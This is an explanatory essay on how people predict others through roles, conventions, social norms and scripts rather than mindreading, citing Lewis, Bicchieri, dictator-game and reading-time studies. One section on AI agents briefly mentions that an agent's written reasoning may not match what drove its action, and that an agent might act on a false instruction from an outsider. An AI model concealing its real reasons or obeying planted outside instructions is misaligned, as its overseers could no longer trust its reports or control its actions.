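# Predicting others through roles, norms and incentives rather than reading their minds

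## Two ways to predict what a person will do

Folk psychology is the everyday understanding people use to anticipate what others will do and to make sense of it afterwards. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about what this understanding consists of, and a simple case illustrates the disagreement. A customer at a garage finishes the paperwork and puts car keys and a phone on the counter. The mechanic looks down, and the customer knows without thinking that the mechanic will take the keys, even though the two may never have met. If another customer reached for the same keys, their owner would be alarmed. The scene comes from an experiment on roles in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, by Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger. A role is a position, such as mechanic or cashier, that carries expected behaviour whoever holds it.

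One explanation is that the customer works out what is in the mechanic's mind. The mechanic wants to repair the car and believes that this requires the keys, so the mechanic will pick them up. Mindreading, or theory of mind, means working out a particular person's beliefs, desires or intentions to explain or predict what that person does. The other explanation is that the customer relies only on knowing what mechanics do in garages. Both methods give the same prediction, so a correct prediction does not show which one the customer used. The difference matters because strangers can rely on one another while knowing almost nothing of each other's thoughts if people mostly use the second method, and people might be able to rely on artificial agents in the same way.

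### The standard view and its test

For a long time, most philosophers took the first explanation for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, last revised November 2025) gives three minimum requirements for mindreading on the standard view. A mindreader must attribute attitudes to the other person, including at least beliefs and desires. They must also identify what the person believes or wants, and understand how these attitudes interact. For example, someone who wants coffee will go to the kitchen for it only if they think there is coffee there.

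Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, takes a typical example from a textbook, the prediction that Mary will miss the faculty meeting because she believes Fred will be there and she cannot stand him. The predictor attributes a belief (Fred will come) and a desire (to avoid Fred) to Mary, adds a general law that people act to fulfil their desires, other things being equal, and concludes that she will stay away. Supporters of the "theory theory" hold that people apply such laws much as a scientist applies a theory. Supporters of the rival "simulation theory" hold that people run the other person's beliefs and desires through their own decision-making and use the result as their prediction. Both camps agreed that people predict behaviour from beliefs and desires, but they disagreed about how. Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, recall that the leading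 participants in the debate rarely considered whether people might have other ways of predicting behaviour.

The favourite experiment among supporters of this view comes from developmental psychology. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner showed children a puppet, Maxi, whose mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard and moves it to another while he is away. The children were asked where Maxi would look when he came back, and none of those between three and four gave the right answer. A child who merely reports where the chocolate is will fail this test, which psychologists came to call the false-belief task. Passing seems to require the child to keep Maxi's picture of the world apart from the child's own. A 2001 meta-analysis drew on 178 studies of this kind, and many researchers treated a pass as the sign that a child had acquired the last component of a mature theory of mind.

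The design also removes most of the information the customer in the garage could use. Maxi has no role, and there is no rule about which cupboard a puppet should open. The task may therefore be a good test of whether a child can reason about beliefs and still be very weak evidence of how often anyone needs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same complaint from critics who find the experiments contrived.

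Andrews doubts that passing the false-belief task proves that a child is reasoning about beliefs. In *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*, on The Brains Blog, Andrews suggests that children may have learned only that people look for things where they left them. For example, when a toddler carries off the car keys, the mother still reaches for the hook where she left them. Children in some small-scale societies pass the task years later than children in industrialised ones, and Andrews conjectures that this is because they have had fewer chances to watch people mislay objects. In a study by Andrews and Verbeek, children were asked to explain their answers. No three-year-olds and only 15% of four- and five-year-olds said anything that could count as attributing a belief, and most just described the situation.

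This is suggestive, but children can use a concept well before they can talk about it. The learned rule is also narrow. It covers Maxi's chocolate but not another common version of the task, in which a child discovers that a sweets box holds pencils and must say what a newcomer will think is inside. That would take a second rule, about boxes and their labels, and each added rule makes the explanation less appealing.

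Results with infants conflict. Between 2005 and 2007, several teams reported that children of 13 to 25 months pass versions of the false-belief task that need no language, which would mean that children grasp belief very early. But in a multi-laboratory study by Schuwerk and colleagues (2025), described in the encyclopedia entry, 703 adults looked ahead to where an agent would go based on whether the agent knew something, while 521 toddlers did not. The toddlers did anticipate actions from goals. The study compared knowledge with ignorance, which is not quite the same as testing false belief, but its results make it harder to hold that small children deal with people by tracking what each of them thinks.

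### The challenge

In *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, the philosopher Adam Morton (1996) challenges the standard view by separating two claims. Morton accepts the "prediction fact", that people have significant knowledge of what others can and will do. But Morton doubts the "prediction thesis", that the information people use about others when deciding what to do themselves consists largely of predictions that those others will perform specific actions. The paper aims to show that social life could work without such predictions and that they are often too hard to be worth making, though it doesn't directly disprove the thesis.

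Predicting people from their beliefs and desires is difficult partly because no short list of these determines what someone will do. Someone who wants to leave a building and thinks the front door is the only way out may still not use it, because she may also think that opening it will set off a bomb. Morton also worries about cases where people are predicting each other. Suppose Rosemary and Basil want the same parking space. To predict Basil, Rosemary must work out what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and there may be no natural place to stop. Finally, people care about motives as well as results, so thinking a decision through can change the preferences that went into it. Someone might offer a greedy rival an equal share of a sum of money to show contempt, then realise that the rival may be accepting equal shares in the same spirit, and no longer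 want the deal.

Morton sketches a procedure people use, the "mutual strategy", that starts from outcomes. A person first looks for the "standard solutions" to a situation, the results that would seem natural to everyone involved, given what they believe and want. The person then discards any action of their own that could not lead to one of these results, and any that depends on others doing something they can't be expected to do. If there is time, the person repeats the process, then picks from the actions that remain. In Morton's example, Yolanthe has arranged to meet Bruno at the station, but a strike has stopped the trains. She knows that he likes high places and that he knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura above the gorge. Her expectation that Bruno will be there results from her decision and was not a reason for it, and she will not be at all surprised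 if he isn't there.

Yolanthe, though, is plainly reading Bruno's mind, since she uses his tastes and his knowledge of hers. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* (Andrews, 2015) counts Morton's later work among the accounts on which people can predict one another without attributing beliefs and desires, but Morton's 1996 strategy relies on such attributions from its first step. The strategy still adds to the case against the standard view, because in it beliefs and desires yield a usable expectation only after the background, such as a norm or the ethos of a shared culture, has narrowed the possible actions to a handful.

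Heidi Maibom goes further and argues that this background can be enough on its own to predict behaviour. In a 2007 paper that Andrews and colleagues summarise, Maibom describes several kinds of model that people use to understand behaviour. One represents people as pursuing goals, another as having beliefs and desires, and a third as performing their part in a social institution. The example is a waiter, whom a customer can predict correctly by knowing what waiters are supposed to do, even if the customer is wrong about everything the waiter thinks and wants. The customer would need to ask what the waiter was thinking only if the waiter sat down and began to eat the customer's food.

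Andrews's pluralistic folk psychology is the most general version of the challenge. On this view, people use many methods to understand one another, and they do so for many purposes, including justifying and coordinating behaviour. Andrews lists ten methods. Mindreading is one, and others include stereotypes and social roles, the situation, norms, character traits, generalisations from a person's past behaviour, and reference to oneself. For example, an observer expects a driver to stop at a red light because that is what drivers do. Shoppers in a grocery store may take a basket or a trolley, or look around and buy nothing, but nobody expects them to sing an aria or knock over the tinned tomatoes.

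Andrews takes the grocery store as evidence that people are not tracking the causes of behaviour, since someone who knew the causes could say which items a shopper will buy. That inference seems too quick, because a causal model also gives vague predictions when it has little information, as in weather forecasting. Andrews also allows that one could predict the purchases after learning what the shopper intends to cook for dinner, and that is knowledge of an intention. The example does show that norms identify a range of likely actions, often a wide one, and that predicting a single action within it may take knowledge of the individual. The role narrows the range to one action at the garage counter but not in the grocery store.

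Andrews and Maibom deny that mindreading is the usual way to predict what people will do, and Morton doubts that people mostly need specific predictions in the first place. None of the three denies that people have minds, that beliefs and desires help to cause what people do, or that people sometimes work out what another person believes. According to the Brains Blog post, people mindread mainly to explain someone whose behaviour has stopped making sense.

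Not all pluralists want to demote mindreading. Evan Westra argues that we use traits and stereotypes to read minds, since calling someone generous already means expecting them to have certain desires and beliefs. Roles could be treated in the same way, and Baker and colleagues do so in part, since they describe a role as a quick way to infer what people know and want as well as what they will do. On this reading, the customer in the garage does attribute to the mechanic a wish to repair the car, and infers it from the word "mechanic". But even if that is right, the customer would attribute the same wish to anyone with that job, so the prediction depends on knowing about the job rather than about this particular mechanic.

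### The institutional stance

Pluralism gives a long list of methods but doesn't explain when people use each one. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) propose a simpler account, arguing that humans have two equally powerful intuitive theories of social life. With the mentalistic stance, people explain and predict unconstrained behaviour through unobservable mental states. With the institutional stance, they interpret behaviour through roles and the rule-like expectations that constrain whoever fills those roles. People use the institutional stance to predict whether the mechanic takes the keys, and the mentalistic stance to predict what the mechanic does after work, when the role no longer applies.

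Jara-Ettinger and Dunham hold that a "generative grammar" supports the institutional stance. In linguistics, a generative grammar is a finite set of elements and rules for combining them, from which a speaker can build an unlimited number of sentences. The social counterpart would let people build a model of a group they have never met out of roles and the relations between them. This would explain how someone watching an unfamiliar sport can identify the referee within minutes and then expect the players to obey that person. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham add that the capacity appears early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, though only humans have it in full. They also argue that it has helped shape history, because people who can reason about institutional structures can change them and invent new ones.

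The distinction between constrained and unconstrained behaviour is useful but needs care, because most behaviour is a mixture of the two. The rules of the job require the mechanic to take the keys, leave some choice about which fault to repair first, and don't cover whether the mechanic mentions the football. Both stances will therefore often apply to the same person in the same minute. How much the institutional stance can predict depends on how tightly the role constrains the person and on whether the person keeps to it, which knowing the rules can't guarantee. People may also reason about roles constantly without having a separate mental system for doing so, and most of what follows about institutions assumes only that they reason this way.

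### From people to AI agents

If people can predict a stranger from a role and its rules, perhaps they can predict a machine the same way. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that plans and acts with little human direction. If the garage gave one the job of ordering parts, a supplier receiving its order would be in much the same position as the customer at the counter, dealing with a stranger who holds a role.

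The supplier might want to know two different things about this agent. The first is its inner states, meaning the goals, beliefs or other conditions inside it that help cause its behaviour. Using these words doesn't require deciding whether a machine has beliefs in the full human sense. Inner transparency is the ability of others to inspect such states. For an AI agent, it could mean examining the computations inside the model or reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, though the written reasoning may not match what drove the action.

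The other thing is a behavioural record, a log of who did what and when. Suppose the log records that the agent ordered forty brake pads at 10:14 and cancelled the order at 10:20. The log would be the same whether the agent found a cheaper seller, misread the stock list, or received a false instruction from an outsider.

Institutions need a record of which agent did what, whatever they decide about transparency. Without knowing which agent placed which order, a supplier cannot send a bill and nobody can impose a penalty or settle a dispute. Complete insight into the agent's goals would not provide that information. Records also help with prediction. In another of Morton's cases, Xantippe posts a rare stamp to a buyer, Carlos, with no written agreement that he will pay. She asks other collectors whether he has a bad reputation rather than trying to work out his character. A reputation is largely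 a summary of past conduct.

Whether AI agents also need to be transparent is harder to settle, and the critics of mindreading offer less reassurance than one might expect. Maibom's customer can ignore the waiter's thoughts only while the waiter behaves like a waiter, and Andrews reserves mindreading for when behaviour stops making sense. A garage owner whose AI agent has just ordered four thousand brake pads is in that situation. With a human employee, the owner would ask what they were thinking and could draw on a lifetime's experience of people to judge the answer.

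## Conventions and social norms

People can predict what a stranger will do from local conventions as well as from the stranger's role. When two drivers meet on a narrow road in the United States, each keeps right and expects the other to do the same, though neither knows anything about the other. Most later work on such cases starts from the analysis in *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever agreed on what words should mean, and he found the answer in situations where people need to coordinate their actions.

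### The driving game

Suppose you and another driver are approaching each other and each of you has to choose a side. You pass safely if you both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise you block each other or collide. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to you and the second is its value to the other driver.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
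|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two good outcomes, and both are equilibria, meaning neither driver could do better by changing sides alone. Your better choice depends on which side you expect the other driver to take. If p is the probability that the other driver keeps right, keeping right is worth p to you on average and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so you should keep right when p is above one half.

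With other payoffs, people need more confidence in what the other will do. In one of Lewis's examples, two people each choose between a risky option and a safer one. The risky option is worth 3 if both choose it, but −26 to both if only the first person does. The safer option is worth 1 if both choose it and 0 if only the first person does. The first person should take the risky option only if the other is more than 90% likely to take it too. A common interest is therefore not always enough to make people predictable.

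The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition that Lewis reached. A regularity in a group's behaviour, such as keeping right, is a convention if these conditions hold whenever the situation arises:

1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
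4. Everyone wants everyone to follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible regularity exists, such as keeping left, which everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one did.

It must also be common knowledge that the conditions hold, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

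The fourth condition excludes some stable patterns of behavior. Lewis imagines a party where all the guests dress alike and none wants to change clothes, but some would like a few others to dress differently so they could sneer at them. The pattern is stable, but it isn't a convention, because some guests don't want everyone else to conform. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, so eating and sleeping don't count, although everybody does them. Fines for driving on the wrong side make no important difference on this account, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, whatever the police did.

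### Why mutual expectation never picks a side

The definition describes a convention that already exists, but two drivers without one still have to settle on a side. If you try to do this by reasoning, you'll keep right if you expect the other driver to, and they'll keep right if they expect you to. So you need to know what they expect of you, which depends on what they think you expect of them, and so on. Rosemary and Basil, who were rivals, had this problem with their parking space, but here it arises between people who want the same thing.

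Further reasoning about what the other driver expects doesn't settle which side to choose. If they think you expect them to keep right, they will expect you to keep right, so they will keep right, and so should you, but the same reasoning works equally well for "left". Swapping the two labels also leaves the payoff table unchanged, so no argument from the payoffs and the drivers' rationality can favour one side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in a game like this choose at random under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how rational players choose between equilibria. Two drivers who did so would fail to pass each other half the time.

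Lewis points out that an expectation at any level would break the tie, because you could work back down from it to a decision. But the expectation has to come from outside the reasoning, usually from precedent. If drivers have kept right before, keeping right stands out from keeping left. Lewis treats precedent as one kind of salience, the quality of standing out from the alternatives. The idea of salience came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

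Driving on the right sustains itself, whether it began by agreement or by luck, because each driver who keeps right adds to the evidence that drivers keep right. A driver needs very little information to take part. Lewis was not sure he could cite even one particular case of someone driving on the right in the United States, but he knew perfectly well that people there do. An oncoming stranger will have had much the same experience as he had, even if they have never seen any of the same cars.

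In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they would get a busy signal, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, and newcomers learned this from experience or from being told, a small case of mindshaping (the ways people train one another to be predictable). A single precedent might not have been enough to establish what to do. Suppose Alice rang Ben yesterday and also rang back when the line went dead. That fits both "Alice rings back" and "the original caller rings back". If Ben rings Alice today and the line goes dead again, Alice should ring back under the first rule, but Ben should under the second. People need a variety of past cases to tell which rule others are following.

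The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's salience gives nobody a reason to choose it, since others may not choose it. Brian Skyrms argues from evolutionary models that a convention can grow out of chance differences in how people first behave, without any need for salience. Robert Sugden replies that people need something like salience to learn from the past. A record of drivers keeping right fits both the rule "keep right" and the rule "keep right until midnight, then keep left", so drivers can rely on the record only because they all extend it in the same way. Sugden seems to be right, and if so, precedent works only among people who notice the same similarities.

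### Starting from the solution

For Lewis, people form expectations about one another and then choose. Adam Morton's mutual strategy reverses that order by starting from the standard solutions to a situation. Morton later developed it into "solution thinking", in which a person first thinks of an outcome that the others would want and would believe the person is aiming for. The person then works out what everyone would have to do to bring it about, does their own part and expects the others to do theirs. Common beliefs are then an output of coordination rather than an input, as Guala (2018) puts it in *Coordination, team reasoning, and solution thinking*.

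Morton's first step still contains a belief about other people's beliefs. Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, remove that belief. In their example, Ann and Bob must collect their children from nursery and buy dinner on the way home from work. Ann works near the supermarket and Bob near the nursery, and Ann has left her phone at the office, so Bob can't call her. The best plan is obviously for Ann to shop and Bob to fetch the children, but standard game theory can't rule out the worse plan in which they swap errands. If Ann expected Bob to shop, her best response would be to fetch the children, and if Bob expected Ann to fetch them, his would be to shop.

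Ann can avoid this circle with what Colombo and Guala call belief-less reasoning. She and Bob each want the best result, and the best way to get it is for her to shop and for him to go to the nursery. She concludes that they will do this, and only then forms an expectation about Bob. Colombo and Guala argue that this is rational as well as convenient, because Ann can reach an answer by thinking about what she and Bob both want, but not by thinking about Bob's beliefs when those depend on hers.

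In a rival theory, team reasoning, Ann asks what "we" should do instead of what she should do. This also gives the right answer, but Ann benefits from thinking like a team member only if Bob does the same, so deciding whether to think as a team is another coordination problem.

Belief-less reasoning is less helpful when two drivers must choose which side of the road to drive on. Unlike Ann and Bob, who have one best outcome, the drivers have two equally good ones, so they can't choose a side just by considering what everyone wants. They need precedent to make one side the obvious solution. Once they have it, the two accounts give the same prediction of what the drivers will do and differ only on whether each driver's expectation comes before the decision or along with it.

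*Coordination without meta-representation* (Colombo and Guala, 2021) presents evidence that people use both kinds of reasoning, and that they represent others' beliefs less often when coordinating than when competing. That would fit the contrast between the two drivers and the rivals for the parking space. Both kinds of reasoning still require some understanding of other minds, since Ann has to know what Bob wants, and Guala's *Solving the Hi-lo Paradox* describes the techniques involved as "minimal mindreading".

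### Whether conventions need beliefs about beliefs

Lewis's definition seems to make convention a poor alternative to mindreading. If keeping right has to be common knowledge, each driver must know that the others know that everyone keeps right, and so on. Drivers would have to track layers of beliefs held by people they have never met.

Lewis partly answers this in the book. People rarely have expectations above about the fourth level, and any ordinary situation that could justify a high-level expectation would also justify the simple one directly. Someone who has watched traffic for years can conclude that the next car will keep right without considering what its driver thinks. Higher-level beliefs add reasons for the same choice but aren't necessary. Lewis also accepts that a child may conform to the conventions of a language without a reason to. His definition doesn't count this child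 as a party to the convention, but other people can predict the child just as well.

Other philosophers would drop or weaken the requirement. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know that they could have spoken differently, so their language fails Lewis's test, although it is conventional by any ordinary standard. Game theorists have also modelled players who know far less than Lewis's. In "fictitious play", each player counts how often the others have chosen each action and picks the best reply, ignoring what the others want or how they reason. A driver using this method who had seen seven cars out of ten keep right would keep right too, and once everyone keeps right, they all continue to do so. The experimental evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some studies in which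 small groups developed signalling conventions much as models with very little rationality predict, and others in which people's use of language fits a model that assumes more reasoning.

So Lewis's definition may describe what a fully informed participant would know, but people need to know much less to follow a convention or to predict someone who follows it. Beliefs about beliefs matter more when a convention changes. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, drivers' past experience on Swedish roads led them to expect traffic on the left. To keep right safely on the first morning, they had to trust that other drivers had heard about the change and trusted everyone else to have heard too. This was still a belief about drivers in general, so nobody had to work out what a particular driver was thinking.

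### From conventions to social norms

Once everyone else keeps right, no driver is tempted to keep left, but many other rules require people to give something up. A diner who will never return to a restaurant would save money by leaving no tip, however many other people tip. Tipping fails Lewis's fourth condition because each diner would prefer to be the exception.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one disappoints others and invites their reproach. Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, since rational people could follow a convention without thinking anybody ought to. Gilbert also points to rules that survive even though few people still follow them, such as sending a thank-you note after a dinner party.

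The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates social norms from conventions by asking what a person's willingness to comply depends on. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must think that enough other people, some of whom may be ready to punish violators, expect them to follow it and believe they should (a normative expectation). A diner who tips on these conditions will stop on learning that hardly anyone else tips, or that nobody minds if people don't. A diner who would tip regardless is acting on a personal conviction. Driving on the right is a convention and requires only the empirical expectation, since a driver who expects others to keep right wants to do the same whether or not anyone approves.

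Predicting behaviour from norms is harder than predicting it from conventions, because the prediction depends on the rule and also on whether people think others follow it, whether they think others care, and how much they would give up to comply. A normative expectation is also a belief about what other people believe, although it concerns a group rather than one person. Such expectations may not be the only reason people comply. *Language matters* reports an experiment in which more people complied with a request to donate when it was phrased as an injunction than when it described what other people consider good behaviour.

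### Measuring a norm before predicting from it

Explaining behaviour by norms can easily become circular. If people share money, an observer can say that a norm of sharing made them do it, and if they don't, the observer can say there was no such norm. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) avoids this by measuring the norm in one group of people and using it to predict the behaviour of another.

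In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The same eleven divisions are possible in both versions, so someone who cared only about the final amounts would choose the same division in each.

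In the first experiment, 199 people read about one version and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which Krupka and Weber converted to scores from −1 to 1. Raters earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. This made the task a coordination game like Lewis's, with many possible equilibria, and Krupka and Weber expected a shared norm to be the salient solution.

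| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard version | Average rating, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it, even when the result was the same. Ending up with $6 instead of splitting equally lowers the dictator's appropriateness rating by 0.73 points in the standard version and 1.02 in the bully version, which predicts that more people will split equally in the bully version. Going from $6 to the full $10 lowers the rating by another 0.94 points in the standard version but only 0.81 in the bully version, which predicts that dictators who don't split equally will be more likely to take everything in the bully version.

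A different group of 106 students then played as dictators with real money, without the experimenters knowing who gave what. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% in the standard version and 37% in the bully version split the money equally. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, 40% in the standard version and 52% in the bully version left the recipient with nothing. Both differences were in the predicted direction and statistically significant.

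Krupka and Weber also estimated how people trade money against appropriateness, assuming that an action's value is β times the money it brings plus γ times its appropriateness rating. From people's choices, they estimated β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. The best rating is two points above the worst, so the difference is worth 2γ/β, or about $5.66. A reanalysis of an earlier $10 experiment gave almost the same figure, $5.68, but one with $5 at stake gave $2.67, so a predictor probably can't assume that people will give up the same amount of money to follow a norm in every situation.

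Without the money term, the ratings would have predicted the dictators' choices poorly. Nearly all raters thought an equal split appropriate, yet most dictators kept more than half. The same gap appears in a meta-study of 20,813 dictator decisions described in *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games*, where the most common choice was to give nothing and the next most common was to split equally. Krupka and Weber's method can predict how a group's choices will shift when the norm changes, but not which students will keep all the money. It also measures only one of Bicchieri's two expectations, what people think others approve of, and leaves out what they think others do.

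Raters using this method might agree on something other than a norm, or their ratings might depend on who they are. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the role made no difference. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* criticises the original instructions, which asked raters what they themselves believed to be appropriate but paid them for matching everyone else. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the wording more than the idea behind the method.

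### Where conventions and norms stop predicting

People often know more than one norm for the same situation. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the rating method to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. People born inside and outside the United States tried to match the ratings of either someone from their university or someone who shared their origins. Krupka and Weber report from an earlier version of this work that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching with American students than with people from their home country. These students knew both norms and could switch between them. To predict when such a student will arrive for dinner, a host has to know which norm the student thinks applies, and the student may also be unsure which norm the host thinks applies.

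Norms also influence people much less when nobody can see what they do. In one of the experiments that Krupka and Weber reanalysed, dictators could decline to play, keeping the $10 without the recipient ever learning that there had been anything to share. Most dictators given this option took it, and average giving fell by about half. Raters gave declining to play −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping everything, although the money was divided the same way in both cases. The rule "share equally" would have predicted these dictators' choices badly, and ratings collected for this exact situation would have done much better. Conventions are more reliable when nobody is watching, because a driver who secretly prefers the left gains nothing by driving there when everyone else drives on the right.

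Conventions and norms also don't cover every situation. If a call between three people had dropped after two of them had separately rung the third, the residents of Oberlin would have had no clear answer about who should ring back. Schelling's subjects show that people can do much better than chance on a new problem if some solution stands out to all of them, but often nothing does, or different things stand out to different people. When the strike disrupted the trains, Yolanthe had no precedent to follow and had to rely on what she knew about Bruno.

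## Roles, scripts and settings

In his 1953 essay *Common-Sense and Scientific Interpretation of Human Action*, the sociologist Alfred Schutz gave the example of posting a letter. The sender expects postal workers to do what postal workers typically do, so that the letter arrives within a reasonable time. The sender will never meet these workers and may have only a vague idea of what they do with the letter.

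Schutz used "typification" to mean understanding someone as an instance of a type, with typical motives and ways of acting. We know a close friend mostly as an individual, a familiar shopkeeper partly as one, and a worker in a distant sorting office only as a type. Someone posting a letter also has to act like a typical customer, using a stamp and a legible address, so that postal workers can deliver the letter without knowing who wrote it or why.

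The letter writer credits postal workers with motives, such as wanting to do the job they are paid for, but these motives come with the job, like the mechanic's wish to repair the car. Relying on the post also involves more than following a convention like keeping right, where every driver does the same thing. The post works because people in different positions do different things, and nobody needs to know the details of anyone else's part.

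### From the setting to the next act

Someone making this kind of prediction recognises the setting, identifies the other person's role, recalls the script that goes with it (what usually happens, and in what order), and expects the next act. People may well take these steps all at once and without noticing, but it helps to separate them because each can go wrong on its own.

People can often recognise a setting, such as a bank, from its building. But they also hold weddings in parks and raffles in churches, as Heft, Hoch and colleagues (2014) point out in *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived Through Patterns*, and a newcomer can then learn more from what people are doing than from the building. Heft and colleagues tested whether viewers could recognise a setting from movement alone. One of them recorded where people walked, stood and sat in a bank lobby, a library reading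 room, a small restaurant and an ice cream shop, and the team added a basketball practice from video. They turned each person into a blue cylinder on a black background, with a red dot to show which way the person was looking, and left out the furniture and signs that people can also use in everyday life. Across three experiments, the results gave some support to the idea that viewers can recognise settings this way.

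A person's role often matters more than anything they say or do. Baker and colleagues describe a hotel guest in the lobby who is told by a stranger that the guest's room has no clean towels left. If the stranger is wearing a housekeeper's badge, the guest will probably ask for more towels, but the same words from another guest would be alarming. People also infer roles from behaviour. In three studies, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that they do this spontaneously, even while doing another mental task.

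Looking the part doesn't always give someone the powers of a role, though. A fan who runs onto the pitch and kicks the ball into the net hasn't scored a goal, because only a player can. Noyes, Keil and Dunham (2020), in *Institutional Actors*, asked when children come to understand this. They told 120 children about an imaginary island where, for example, people called Cauters decide how to punish rule-breakers. The islanders then decide that a different set of people are the Cauters. Children of four and five thought a former Cauter could still make up a punishment, just as they thought a former healer could still heal people. By eight or nine, children clearly understood that the power to punish depends on the community's recognition, while the ability to heal doesn't. Someone predicting from roles therefore has to know who is currently recognized as holding the role, because a uniform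 or a confident manner doesn't guarantee that recognition.

The idea of a script comes from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand simple stories, which leave out most of what happens. If a customer orders a hamburger, leaves a large tip and goes home, a reader assumes that someone brought the hamburger and that the customer ate it. Schank and Abelson proposed that readers fill such gaps from a stored sequence of restaurant events, with parts for the customer and the waiter. People learn these sequences partly by taking part in them or watching others. *Stories in Action* points out that they also learn them from their parents' stories, gossip and the mass media. Scripts learned secondhand can be wrong. For example, someone who knows courts only from television may expect an English judge to bang a gavel, though English judges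 don't use gavels.

Philosophers disagree about how much scripts can explain. José Luis Bermúdez limits them to highly structured situations that recur in much the same form, and holds that people who use a script don't attribute mental states at all. Eickers (2023), in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, thinks scripts explain more than this. In Eickers's example, asking for bread works in a bakery but not with a stranger carrying bread in the street, and you need no theory of the baker's hidden desires to know this. Eickers adds that scripts contain norms as well as facts, so people who know the script also know how the baker ought to act. People can also combine scripts. Someone who knows how people buy bread and how angry customers behave can anticipate that an angry customer in a bakery might complain about the wait, and that the salesperson might apologise or get angry too.

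This flexibility makes scripts more useful but the theory less distinctive. To use the script for angry customers, the salesperson has to notice this customer's state of mind, namely that he or she is angry. Eickers also allows scripts for individuals, such as a friend who is always loud in crowded bars but not at small gatherings. If scripts can include all this, they cover nearly everything people know about each other, and it's hard to see what would count against the theory. Bermúdez's narrower claim is that in some situations the role and the setting are enough to predict what someone will do. This claim is easier to refute, and it is the one that matters for dealing with strangers.

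### What readers expect of a mechanic

The experiment behind the garage scene tested whether roles create expectations as people read. Baker and colleagues had 300 people read short stories a few words at a time, pressing the space bar to see the next few words while a computer timed them. People slow down when they read something they didn't expect, so reading times can reveal an expectation without anyone asking about it.

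Each reader saw three stories, set in a convenience store, a garage and a café. In the ordinary story, the person with the role did what it requires, as when the mechanic takes the car keys. In another, that person did something else, such as taking the customer's phone. In the third, someone without the role did the role's usual action, as when another customer takes the keys. All the stories ended with the person saying "Thank you", so readers could tell that no explanation was coming. Compared with the ordinary story, readers took about 390 milliseconds longer on those words when the role-holder took the wrong thing, and about 450 milliseconds longer when someone without the role took the usual item. Of 299 readers, 157 were fastest on the ordinary story, when chance would give about 100. Readers also rated the other two versions as more surprising.

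Afterwards, 91% of readers could say who had taken the expected object if it was the person with the role. If it was another customer or a friend, only 70% could, although they had just two answers to choose from. Readers also remembered what the mechanic or cashier had taken more often when it was the expected object (90%) than when it wasn't (77%). Many readers seem to have filled in the story from the script, much as Schank and Abelson's readers fill in the hamburger.

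A second study of 300 people tested what readers expect others to know. In one story, the reader is drinking coffee in a doctor's waiting room when someone remarks that the coffee is probably making "the ulcer in your stomach" even worse. Readers took about 160 milliseconds longer to read the last words when another patient made the remark than when the doctor did. They read faster when the patient mentioned the patient's own ulcer, so the delay wasn't merely a reaction to a patient speaking.

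In August 2026 the same three psychologists published a longer paper in *Communications Psychology*, and the technology news site Silicon Canals describes the paper in detail. It reports studies with the same designs as the earlier two and adds a third, on whether one holder of a role can stand in for another. In one of its stories, a truck belonging to either a postal worker or another customer is blocking the reader's car. Ten minutes later the reader complains, either to that person or to a different one. The times below are averages over all the stories in each study, so the wording in the first column is only an example.

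| What happens in the story | Average time on the last words (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Mechanic takes the car keys | 849 |
| Mechanic takes the phone | 1,021 |
| Another customer takes the car keys | 1,068 |
| Doctor mentions the reader's ulcer | 896 |
| Another patient mentions the reader's ulcer | 1,045 |
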